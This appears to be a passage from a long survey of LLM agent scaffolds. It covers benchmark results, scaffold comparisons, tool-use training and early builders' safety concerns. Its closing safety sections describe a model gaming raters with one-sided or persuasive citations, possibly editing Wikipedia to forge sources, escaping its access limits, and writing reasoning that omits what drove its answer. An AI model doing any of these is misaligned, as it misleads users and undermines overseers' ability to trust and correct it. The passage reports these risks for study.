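To estimate a gain when no larger model happens to match the score, researchers have to assume how scores rise with training. On HotpotQA, LATS scored 71% and ReAct 32%, a difference of 39 points. GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by 15 points with plain prompting. If every tenfold increase in computation adds 15 points, the gain of LATS over ReAct is

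10^(39/15) ≈ 400.

But this curve is based on only two models. The estimate would have been about 90 if GPT-4's lead had been 20 points, and about 8,000 if it had been 10 points. Davidson and colleagues called the estimate very uncertain and left it out of their summary table.

The ratio can also be large because the bigger model performs poorly. The gain of 9 for chain-of-thought comes from PaLM, whose largest version was trained on too little text for its size. Davidson and colleagues used a different family of models and mostly less mathematical tasks, and found gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, a set of algebra problems, the gain was a meaningless 0.05 because the 175-billion-parameter model did worse than the 52-billion-parameter one. Chain-of-thought still raised the larger model's score on those problems by more than ten points.

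The published range is probably too high. Researchers tend to choose tests that suit their method, and they have more reason to report a comparison with a larger model when their own system beats it. Davidson and colleagues also usually kept the highest gain they could calculate for each benchmark.

The ratio leaves out the extra computation for each answer. In AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, a model with 0.3 billion parameters that wrote a million programs per problem outperformed one with 9 billion parameters that wrote a thousand. The larger model had taken about 100 times as much computation to train, so the gain is over 100. But the small model needed roughly 30 times as much computation per problem, even though it used much less for each program. This extra computation matters much more for a service with millions of users than for a single demonstration.

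Gains from different techniques need not multiply. Chain-of-thought and the verifier have gains of about 9 and 26 on GSM8K, with a product of more than 230, but the techniques overlap because the verifier's candidate solutions already spelled out their steps. For Minerva, adding a majority vote raised the estimated gain only from 5 to 6 on GSM8K, but from 67 to 2,400 on university science problems. Davidson and colleagues suspected that each further technique usually adds less on the same task, but had too little data to test this.

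### METR's test of agents

In March 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities of AI agents, measured the effects of training and scaffolding in the same experiment. It wanted to know how much an agent might improve after a safety test, and therefore how large a safety margin the test should include.

METR used 195 tasks in 12 groups, including repairing a broken server, building a small website, answering difficult science questions with web access and making rough numerical estimates. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point success rates had levelled off.

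The simplest scaffold let the model run Python and system commands. Later versions added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. The most elaborate also had the model propose eight actions at every step, and a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings picked the best. This applies best-of-*n* sampling to single actions instead of whole answers.

| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Tasks completed |
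|---|---|---|
| Before OpenAI's further training | Simplest | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 release | Simplest | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 release | Most elaborate | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's further training, which taught the model to follow instructions among other things, raised the success rate by 26 percentage points before rounding. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold had a similar effect. METR's work on the scaffold added another 8 points, but this gain was not statistically significant.

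The scaffold may still have had an effect. If the two margins of error are independent, the margin for the difference is √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 points, so the true gain could be anything from zero to about 16 points. Because both versions attempted the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison might narrow the range.

A rough conversion makes METR's result comparable with the earlier estimates. If GPT-4 used ten times the training computation of GPT-3.5 Turbo and this raised the score by 26 points, the scaffold's 8 points correspond to a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(8/26), or about 2. This estimate is weak because it relies on a curve based on only two models. METR's gain may be smaller than the gains of 5 or more in the survey because METR started from a model that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions and tested it on a broad mix of tasks, while much of the survey compared techniques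 with plainer models on tests that suited those techniques.

The experiment could have overstated the differences, because METR chose tasks that it expected to distinguish between these agents and spent only a day or two on prompts for the version of GPT-4 without further training. It could also have understated them, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service and left out several known techniques. METR's tasks may also have been closer to what OpenAI had trained for than the dangerous tasks that matter for a safety test are.

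More elaborate scaffolds were not always better. A LangChain version of ReAct and an August 2023 version of AutoGPT both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model. The ReAct agent had done very poorly until METR added its own code to shorten long outputs and stop commands that ran too long.

### Holding everything else fixed

Researchers can credit a gain to the scaffold only if the model, the tasks and the budget stay the same. The model can change without notice. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that the hosting company Together AI replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name, so tests before and after the switch used different models.

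The budget includes the computer the agent works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a test on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks an agent solves by typing commands. Anthropic kept the Claude model, scaffold and tasks the same and changed only the limits on resources such as memory. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones.

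Under the strictest memory limits, 5.8% of attempts failed because of infrastructure errors, for example when a program briefly used too much memory and the system shut it down. Tripling the allowance cut these errors to 2.1% but hardly changed the success rate, since most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, extra memory helped the agent solve more tasks, for instance by letting it install large software packages instead of writing the mathematics itself. On SWE-bench, which needs less memory, five times the baseline memory added only 1.54 points.

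Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads of less than three points unless the test conditions are documented and match. Comparisons of scaffolds need the same caution.

### Repeating the test

An agent's score also varies between identical runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked for each task. The standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even with greedy decoding. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) attributes this remaining variation to the infrastructure.

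If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, the difference between two single runs has a margin of error of about 4.2 points (1.96 × 1.5 × √2), so an apparent gain of two or three points could easily be due to chance. Averaging five runs of each version reduces the margin to about 1.9 points.

A statistical test can't replace repeated runs. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) compares versions with and without a scaffold item by item across 3,900 items, so differences in item difficulty don't obscure the result. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that if each version has run only once, even a very small *p*-value establishes only that those two runs differed. Another run of the same scaffold might give a different result.

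Repeating runs is expensive. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, with nine models on nine benchmarks, for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project to test agents under common conditions. They could still afford only one run per task for most combinations, so small differences on the leaderboard should be read with the same caution.

### Reporting the cost

The leaderboard shows each agent's cost alongside its accuracy. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold cost $1,577, though their accuracy differed by only two points. This ninefold difference in cost can't be attributed to the scaffold alone, because the models also differed. OpenAI's models generally did better with SeeAct and Claude models with Browser-Use, so the best scaffold for one model may be a poor choice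 for another.

Extra computation did not reliably help either, as a higher reasoning-effort setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Prices also change quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, for example, so token counts remain useful for comparison after dollar figures are outdated.

### Disclosing the scaffold

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that readers can learn little about a model from an agent's score unless they know the scaffold. In one of their examples, another team's system rewrote its own scaffold, and its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7% to 77.0% with GPT-5.4 as the model throughout. A gain of this size could change the order of models on a leaderboard.

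Researchers can run every model in the same published scaffold, although that scaffold may suit some models better than others. They can also test at least two models in at least two scaffolds to see whether a scaffold's gain carries over to another model.

Zhang and colleagues tried the second method on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs for each combination. The minimal scaffold had no checks or retries. The improved scaffold shortened the context and retried failed tool calls. The full scaffold also checked each step and could return to an earlier state. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

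| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Zhang and colleagues found that switching scaffolds changed a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within a scaffold changed scores by 2.5 to 5 points. They calculated that scaffolds caused 7.8 times as much variance as models. That ratio depends heavily on their choice of models with very similar scores on a coding leaderboard and scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate. They do not claim that it holds elsewhere.

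In six of nine comparisons, two models swapped order when the scaffold changed. Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence that models and scaffolds interact, but three equally good models, ranked at random in each scaffold, would produce 4.5 reversals on average. If chance variation was about as large as in the 60,000 runs and tasks vary independently, the difference between two scores in the table has a margin of error of about 6.6 points. The gains from the full scaffold exceed this margin, but none of the differences between models do.

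Zhang and colleagues propose publishing a "harness card" with each score. It would list the agent's tools and budgets, how the program builds the context, its rules for retrying and stopping, its checks on the output, the records it keeps and the actions that need human approval. They accept that a deployed agent combines a model and a scaffold, so a buyer may care only about the combined score, but a reader who wants to know which part produced the gain needs the card.

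Flaws in a scaffold can go unnoticed even when its code is public. Kapoor and colleagues tested airline customer-service agents with a scaffold from the benchmark's public repository. They had spent about $1,000 on the tests before an automated search of the agents' logs revealed that the worked examples in the scaffold's prompt included test tasks. They discarded all the results from that scaffold.

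## Does a scaffold's gain come from the scaffold or from the model inside it?

The gain comes from both the scaffold and the model, in proportions that vary with the model, the task and the scaffold. A scaffold can supply things that no model has by itself, such as a computer to run programs on or a memory that outlasts a single call. But when researchers keep the model fixed and swap one capable scaffold for another, success rates usually differ by only a few percentage points, and which scaffold does better often depends on the model. Several of the largest differences arose because a scaffold discarded something the model needed.

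### Three explanations

One explanation is that the scaffold adds an ability the model lacks. A language model can't look up today's exchange rate by itself, however good its weights are, but a search tool can. If this explains a gain, the gain should last as models improve and disappear when the tool is removed.

The gain may also come from elicitation, in which the scaffold only brings out an ability already in the model's weights. The same scaffold could then help one model much more than another, and it could do nothing for a model that lacks the ability.

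The remaining explanation is that the scaffold makes up for something the model has not yet learned in training, such as how to write a command or keep to a plan. Once later training teaches the model that skill, a plain scaffold works as well as an elaborate one.

| Explanation | If the model improves | If another scaffold with the same tools replaces the first |
|---|---|---|
| Added ability | The gain lasts | Little change |
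| Elicitation | The gain may grow or shrink, depending on how much ability is still hidden | A large change only if one scaffold gets in the model's way |
| Gap-filling | The gain shrinks toward zero | A large change for weak models, little for strong ones |

Two results from 2022 show that the model matters, but neither shows whether a scaffold's gain shrinks as models improve. SayCan planned better when PaLM replaced an older model on the same robot. The smaller PaLM models did worse with ReAct's prompts until they were fine-tuned to use the method.

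### Swapping scaffolds around the same model

Epoch AI reported that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Epoch called the scaffold the biggest single influence on overall performance, especially for weaker models. Its article includes no margins of error for these figures. Both exceed the roughly four points by which two single runs can differ through chance, but they are maximums, so they are a poor guide to the effect of a typical switch.

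In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Each model-scaffold pair attempted each task once, with the same task instructions, nearly the same system prompt and a 15-minute limit.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus, tasks solved | MiniMax M2.5, tasks solved | Qwen, tokens per solved task | MiniMax, tokens per solved task |
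|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

The scaffolds' success rates differ by at most eight points with either model. The 95% interval for the eight-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points. Goose trails by two points with Qwen, but the interval for that gap includes a lead for Goose. Each task is worth two points, and 50 tasks are too few to show whether the scaffolds' success rates differ.

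OpenCode used about forty times as many tokens as Goose. Vats and Golev found that it did not take many more turns but used far more tokens in each one. With Qwen, the figures work out at roughly 750 tokens per turn for Goose and about 26,000 for OpenCode. An agent that resends its instructions and history every turn would normally need much more than 750, so Goose's counter may leave some tokens out, and the ratio may be too high. Vats and Golev consider the ratio sound because it uses each scaffold's reported total, but they also list differences in token accounting among its possible causes.

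In February 2026, METR tested whether the scaffolds that companies sell with their models outperform its own scaffolds. It measured each model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in a simple ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in METR's Triframe. Triframe, which is more elaborate than Codex, has one copy of the model give advice before each action, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals.

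METR repeatedly resampled its results to estimate the uncertainty, counting how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe was probably somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The commercial scaffolds had some disadvantages in this test. Their makers designed them to work with a person who checks in, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. METR also used GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI had trained for Codex. The token limit seems to have mattered little, because quadrupling it for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code hardly changed the preliminary result.

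### Comparing a swap with a rerun

None of these comparisons measured how much the score changes when the same scaffold is run again. Liu and Han (2026) measured this in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by repeating many of their runs with nothing changed. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line.

On the 45 hardest usable tasks from SWE-bench Verified, rerunning the same model in the same scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks (the median over pairs of runs). Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. The model tended to edit the same files regardless of the scaffold.

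The remaining tasks give a more precise comparison of success rates. The table shows each combination's first run on 445 of them (391 for Claude Opus 5.5).

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 93.1% | 82.7% | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| Claude Code | 95.1% | 82.7% | 78.2% | 69.7% |
| OpenCode | 93.4% | 82.9% | 70.1% | 66.6% |

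Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This is strong evidence that Claude Code's extra tools and long instructions added little to the success rate on these tasks. It isn't evidence that tools in general add little, because all three scaffolds let the model do nearly the same things. A model with a command line can already read files, edit them and run tests.

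The exception in the table is OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B, which trailed the other two by eight to nine points. Liu and Han traced much of this gap to a limit on the length of a single response. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode ended the attempt. This happened in 34 attempts, and all but one failed. Raising the limit recovered some of the lost tasks, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

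On the 45 hardest tasks, however, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and it kept that lead in a second run. On the larger set, with the same model, their scores differed by less than two points. A developer who had tested only one of these models or task sets would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about OpenCode.

The cost gap between scaffolds also depended on the model, but it was much smaller than fortyfold. The most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, and less than 10% more with Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks. Liu and Han did not test Goose.

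Their review of other experiments also suggests that some published gaps between scaffolds may be so wide because experimenters connected some scaffolds to the benchmark more carefully than others. In one comparison of five scaffolds, the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

### When a scaffold helps one model and hinders another

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked for the same pattern across a wider range of work, using public results for 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The leaderboard included results for many models in both a general scaffold and one made for the benchmark.

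On ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis for scientific problems, switching to a scaffold that debugs its own code made every model more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, switching to a research scaffold helped some models and hurt others, and two models picked at random had only a 58% chance of staying in the same order. Gundlach and colleagues found roughly as many switches with mixed effects as switches that helped every model. In the best cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost.

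They also calculated that scaffolds explained more of the variation in accuracy than models did, after allowing for cost and benchmark. That result is fragile because most of the scaffolds appeared on only one benchmark, so it is hard to tell a good scaffold from an easy test, and because all the comparisons depend on the general scaffold used as the baseline. Most combinations were run only once, so some of the reversals on GAIA may also be due to chance.

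Starace (2026) tested the gap-filling prediction more directly in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. He pre-registered the hypothesis that the most capable models would be the least sensitive to the scaffold. He then compared ReAct with a scaffold that plans before acting and one with separate planning, acting and rating roles. Five models attempted each question three times.

The prediction failed. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 20 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 14 for the much stronger Claude Opus 4.7, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5. A software defect had interrupted many Claude attempts in the two planning scaffolds. When Starace excluded those attempts, the gap for Opus grew to 28 points, the largest in the study.

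The 28-point difference does not measure planning alone, though, because the ReAct scaffold had a web browser while the other two had a search tool. Leaving out the interrupted attempts also assumes that the defect affected easy and hard questions equally. And Starace had turned off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, which may have made a written plan more helpful. The experiment is evidence against the idea that scaffolds stop mattering as models improve, but it may overstate how much they matter to models in normal use.

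### What happens when the scaffold forgets

A scaffold also controls which earlier text the model receives, and this can matter more than the tools. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Sydney Lewis (2026) tested this by running Qwen3.6 on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks in two versions of the same scaffold. The plain version kept the whole history and stopped when the history no longer fit in the context. The managed version shortened old tool results as the context filled and told the model when it was repeating itself.

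| Size of context | Tasks solved, plain version | Tasks solved, managed version |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 |

Managing the history let the model solve two-thirds more tasks when the context was small, but made no difference when it was large. Enlarging the context helped more than the managed scaffold did, as gap-filling predicts, although here the gap closed because the model had more space, not because of further training. Lewis, who also built the scaffold, ran each version once per task. With the large context on FeatureBench, another set of coding tasks, the managed version still repaired more of the required behaviour but completed no more tasks.

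Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, found the same pattern with four other models and five ways of managing the context. Most of the benefit came from preventing context overflows that would have ended runs.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, had a different kind of memory problem. In September 2026, it received two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small abstract games without instructions, where an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% in the organisation's Standard scaffold and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter scaffold.

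In the Standard scaffold, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter used OpenAI's own context management, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacted long conversations by replacing the older part with a shorter version. Neither feature gives the model any facts about the games or a program that solves them.

The two headline scores also come from different reasoning-effort settings. The gap is slightly smaller, at 36 points, when both scaffolds use maximum effort, and larger at the other settings in the table.

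| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The last row is hard to explain by preserved reasoning alone. If the model wrote no hidden reasoning at that setting, there was none to preserve, so the gain of more than 60 points must have come from compaction or some other difference in how the adapter handled the conversation. ARC Prize did not test the features separately. At maximum effort, the higher-scoring run also cost less, about $17,000 instead of $26,000.

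Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official scaffold of the time, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, Sol scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but its explanation is plausible because it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and the official scaffold discarded that reasoning.

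ARC Prize now publishes both scores, which it treats as measuring different things. The Standard scaffold compares models from different companies under the same simple conditions, where deciding what to write down is part of the test. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory its developer designed for it.

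Comparing scores from different scaffolds exaggerates the models' progress. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard scaffold. Astra scored 62.7% in that scaffold. The newer model therefore accounts for about 55 points of the gain, and the provider's context management for up to 37 more.

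### How tool use moved into training

In 2022, most scaffolds had to teach the model their commands in the prompt. WebGPT and Toolformer had learned theirs through fine-tuning, but only for a fixed set of tools. In June 2023, OpenAI introduced function calling, which made the skill general. A developer sends the model a description of each available function, with its name, its purpose and the inputs it needs. OpenAI had fine-tuned its models to recognise when a function would help and to reply in a standard format, for example:

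`{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Paris"}}`

The developer's program still runs the function, but it no longer needs worked examples of the format, and it can offer functions that were not in the model's training data. Early versions sometimes produced malformed calls or invented inputs. In August 2024, OpenAI added an option that blocks any token that would break the required format. This guarantees that the call is well formed, but its inputs can still be wrong, such as the wrong city in a weather request.

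Learning to write single calls doesn't teach a model to carry out a long task. For that, developers turned to reinforcement learning with tools. The model attempts whole tasks with real tools, such as repairing a program, and an automatic check scores the result, for instance by running the program's tests. In a simple form of the method, training changes the weights in the direction

E[(*R* − *b*) · Σ ∇ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)].

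Here *R* is the attempt's score, *b* is the average score of similar attempts, and E is the average over many attempts. The sum covers only the tokens *x*ₜ that the model wrote, because it shouldn't learn to write the tools' output. When an attempt scores above *b*, training makes all of its commands and reasoning more likely. The model can learn when to search again, try another approach or stop, without anyone demonstrating these choices. OpenAI trained o3 this way.

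Training has taken over some parts of the 2022 scaffolds and left others in place.

| Part of a 2022 scaffold | What replaced it, if anything |
|---|---|
| Worked examples of the command format | Training on function calls |
| A prompt that asks for reasoning before each action | Reasoning learned through reinforcement learning |
| A router or fixed chain that picks the next step | The model's own choice, for many tasks |
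| Code that runs the tools | Still necessary |
| Code that decides what stays in the context | Still necessary, though the model may write the summaries |
| Limits on time, cost and permitted actions | Still necessary |

Recent tests support the upper half of the table. Fan and colleagues added a written plan that the model had to keep up to date. The plan helped weaker models finish more tasks, but for stronger ones it mainly saved money by cutting repeated checks. Ready-made tools for reading and editing files helped only the models that were poor at writing shell commands. When Liu and Han removed either the editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on the 45 hard tasks.

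Training can also make a model work better in one scaffold than in others. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that Anthropic can improve Claude and Claude Code together in a way that outsiders can't copy, and they found exceptionally good results for that pairing on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Kishanthan Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another, while the original models varied far less. But Liu and Han's own test found no clear advantage for a model in its developer's scaffold. Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

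### How far each explanation holds

When a tool gives a model access to something outside itself, the gain comes from the ability the tool adds. Better training can't give a model news from after its training or a robot arm to lift a sponge. The comparisons of 2025 and 2026 barely test this, because almost all of the scaffolds in them could search or run commands. But they are evidence against a broader claim that Epoch AI's figures might suggest, that a more elaborate scaffold with the same tools reliably adds several points.

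Elicitation best explains Astra's scores and the cases where a scaffold helps one model but not another. However, almost any gain can be explained as hidden ability after the fact. The explanation is more convincing when the scaffold supplied no new information, as with compaction or Lewis's shortened tool results. Even then, the scaffold deserves part of the credit, because a model has no memory between calls unless a program provides one. Whether Astra's ability on ARC-AGI-3 is closer to 63% or 99% depends on whether the model is expected to keep good notes itself.

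Gap-filling explains the worked examples, command formats and reasoning prompts that took up so much of the work in 2022. It has so far been a poor basis for predicting that scaffolds will fade away. Astra, the strongest model in any of these tests, still gained more than 35 points from a change of scaffold. One reason is that better models take on longer tasks, which create new gaps. GPT-3 needed help to write a valid search command, while Astra needed help to keep track of what it had learned over a long game. Gundlach and colleagues think future models might build whatever tools they need as they go, but consider it more likely that scaffolds will matter as much as they do now, or more.

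## What did the builders of 2021 and 2022 say about safety?

Researchers who built these systems expected scaffolds to make language models easier to supervise, but also to give the models new ways to cause harm. A scaffold's intermediate steps are text, so people can read and correct them, but a scaffold may also let a model follow links, run code or move a robot arm. WebGPT's developers discussed both points at length, and their project led to an argument on the forum LessWrong about whether OpenAI should have built it.

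### Steps that people can read

WebGPT gave references largely to help the contractors who compared its answers. Nakano and colleagues expected references to make the ratings more accurate and consistent, since it is easier to write clear instructions for judging whether a source supports a claim than for judging whether the claim is true. Users can also check the sources, and researchers can inspect the whole browsing session.

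WebGPT was also meant as practice for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means getting AI that is about as capable as people at most tasks to do what people want. Jacob Hilton, one of WebGPT's lead developers, explained the motivation in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022). Hilton thought that language models could be made truthful within a few years, and that doing so resembled aligning AGI in many ways.

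SayCan gave every available skill two scores, one for the probability PaLM assigned it and one for its affordance. If the robot did not choose the sponge, a person could check which score was low. ReAct's transcripts separated the model's thoughts from the text that Wikipedia returned. Yao and colleagues argued that this let readers distinguish what the model had looked up from what it had supplied itself. They relied on reading transcripts this way to count invented facts, because the HotpotQA score alone would not show whether a correct answer came with invented facts.

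Zeng and colleagues made a similar point in the broader-impact section of the Socratic Models paper. Their models exchanged ordinary language, so even a non-expert could follow much of what the system did.

### Ought's case for supervising the process

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, contrasted systems that learn from feedback on their final results with systems that work through steps people understand and get feedback on each step.

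Nobody can score a forecast of how a new law will affect employment in ten years until the ten years are over. Training on outcomes would therefore need a substitute, such as how convincing people find the forecast, and a capable model could then learn to be convincing without being accurate. If the system works in steps, people can check now whether it chose comparable laws, read the studies correctly and allowed for the differences.

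Stuhlmüller and Byun expected supervising the process to be useful first for tasks like this one, including policy decisions and theoretical research. They thought it would also be safer in the long run, because powerful systems trained on outcomes might find harmful ways to score well. They warned that developers who came to rely on outcome-based methods would find them hard to abandon.

Systems built from supervised steps may perform worse than models trained on outcomes. A model trained on outcomes can use any strategy that raises its score, including ones nobody would have thought to write down as a step. Reppert and colleagues acknowledged that step-by-step systems might need extra tools to remain competitive, and built ICE partly for that reason.

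A DeepMind experiment from November 2022 gave Ought's argument some support. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained models on GSM8K with feedback on either the final answers or the individual steps. Both approaches led to similar numbers of wrong answers. But getting the reasoning right too required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated it. Their best system used faulty reasoning in 3.4% of the solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system. Steps in school mathematics are unusually easy to check, so this is weaker evidence about policy forecasts.

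WebGPT's training was closer to the outcome-based kind, since its reward model had no information about the searches behind an answer.

### When readable steps mislead

Nakano and colleagues warned that their training could reward persuasive references instead of representative ones. A model can raise its score by quoting pages that support its answer and leaving out pages that contradict it. Even if every quotation is genuine, the contractor cannot easily notice what is missing.

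The WebGPT paper reports early signs of the model selecting one-sided evidence, in its tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. For example, a model asked why a certain herbal remedy works might look for explanations and never search for trials in which the remedy failed. The paper predicts that the problem will grow with more capable models and more subjective questions. It suggests debate as one remedy, in which developers train models to find evidence both for and against a claim.

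References could also make people trust WebGPT too much. Nakano and colleagues noted that it made false statements less often than GPT-3, but that its citations made its answers look more authoritative. Fewer errors can therefore mislead more people. Suppose that one system is wrong 40% of the time and readers believe half of its answers, true or false. It misleads them 20% of the time. A system with citations that is wrong only 25% of the time misleads them more often, 22.5% of the time, if they believe 90% of its answers. (These numbers are invented.)

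Written reasoning may also leave out what determined the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, tested this by asking models each multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

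Both models date from early 2025, and models can often answer questions like these without writing out their reasoning. Written reasoning may be more revealing on tasks that a model can't do without it. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that a ReAct thought reliably explains the action that follows.

The program records which commands it ran and what came back, so those parts of a transcript are more trustworthy than the model's thoughts. A reader can be sure that ReAct searched for the High Plains. The thought before the search is just model output. Editing a thought can change what the model does next, as the ALFWorld demonstration showed, but this doesn't prove that the original thought was a complete account of the model's reasons.

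### WebGPT and the live web

WebGPT had live access to the web during both training and use. Nakano and colleagues wrote that if the model could also fill in forms, it could edit Wikipedia to support its answer and then cite the edited page as a reliable source. The program's check on quotations would not catch this, because the quoted words would be on the page.

The model could learn to forge sources without a person showing it how. If it forged one by chance and the answer scored highly, reinforcement learning would make it more likely to do so again. The best version of WebGPT instead used best-of-64 sampling, which could still have selected an answer with a forged source but would not have made the model more likely to forge one.

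Nakano and colleagues judged the actual risk to be very low. The model could send queries to Bing and follow existing links, but it could not directly edit a page. This was a strong restriction, though opening a link can sometimes change something, such as confirming a subscription. In its announcement of WebGPT, OpenAI acknowledged that following links could have side effects, but considered the model far from capable of exploiting them dangerously. In the paper, Nakano and colleagues also accepted that a capable enough system might find a way around its limits, citing Max Harms's science-fiction novel *Crystal Society*.

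The low estimate therefore depended partly on the model's lack of ability, a reason that would stop applying as models improved. Nakano and colleagues concluded that developers should require stronger proof of safety before giving more capable models web access, "even at train time". A safety test held after training would come too late to prevent harm that the model causes during training.

They suggested tripwire tests to catch a model early if it tried to exploit its access. They did not say how much proof a given level of ability would require, or who should decide whether a developer had provided it.

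### Precautions in ReAct and Socratic Models

In ReAct's one-paragraph ethics statement, Yao and colleagues warned that a model connected to the web or a physical environment might look up private or inappropriate information or take harmful actions. They limited their experiments to Wikipedia and WebShop, which they described as free of private information, and left dangerous actions out of the model's commands. The model could not edit Wikipedia or make real purchases in WebShop. They asked other researchers to consider these risks before designing more extensive experiments.

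Those limits applied only to the experiments. Nothing in ReAct's method prevented users from adding a command that made real purchases. Five months later, AutoGPT offered a mode that ran commands without asking the user.

Zeng and colleagues were more concerned with who could build such systems. Socratic Models needed no training and little computing power, so people could quickly assemble new applications from existing models. Zeng and colleagues saw this as the method's main benefit, but also as a risk, because it made unintended and harmful uses easier. They recommended monitoring these uses over time and checking the system's output, which could reflect biases in the models' training data.

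### The argument on LessWrong

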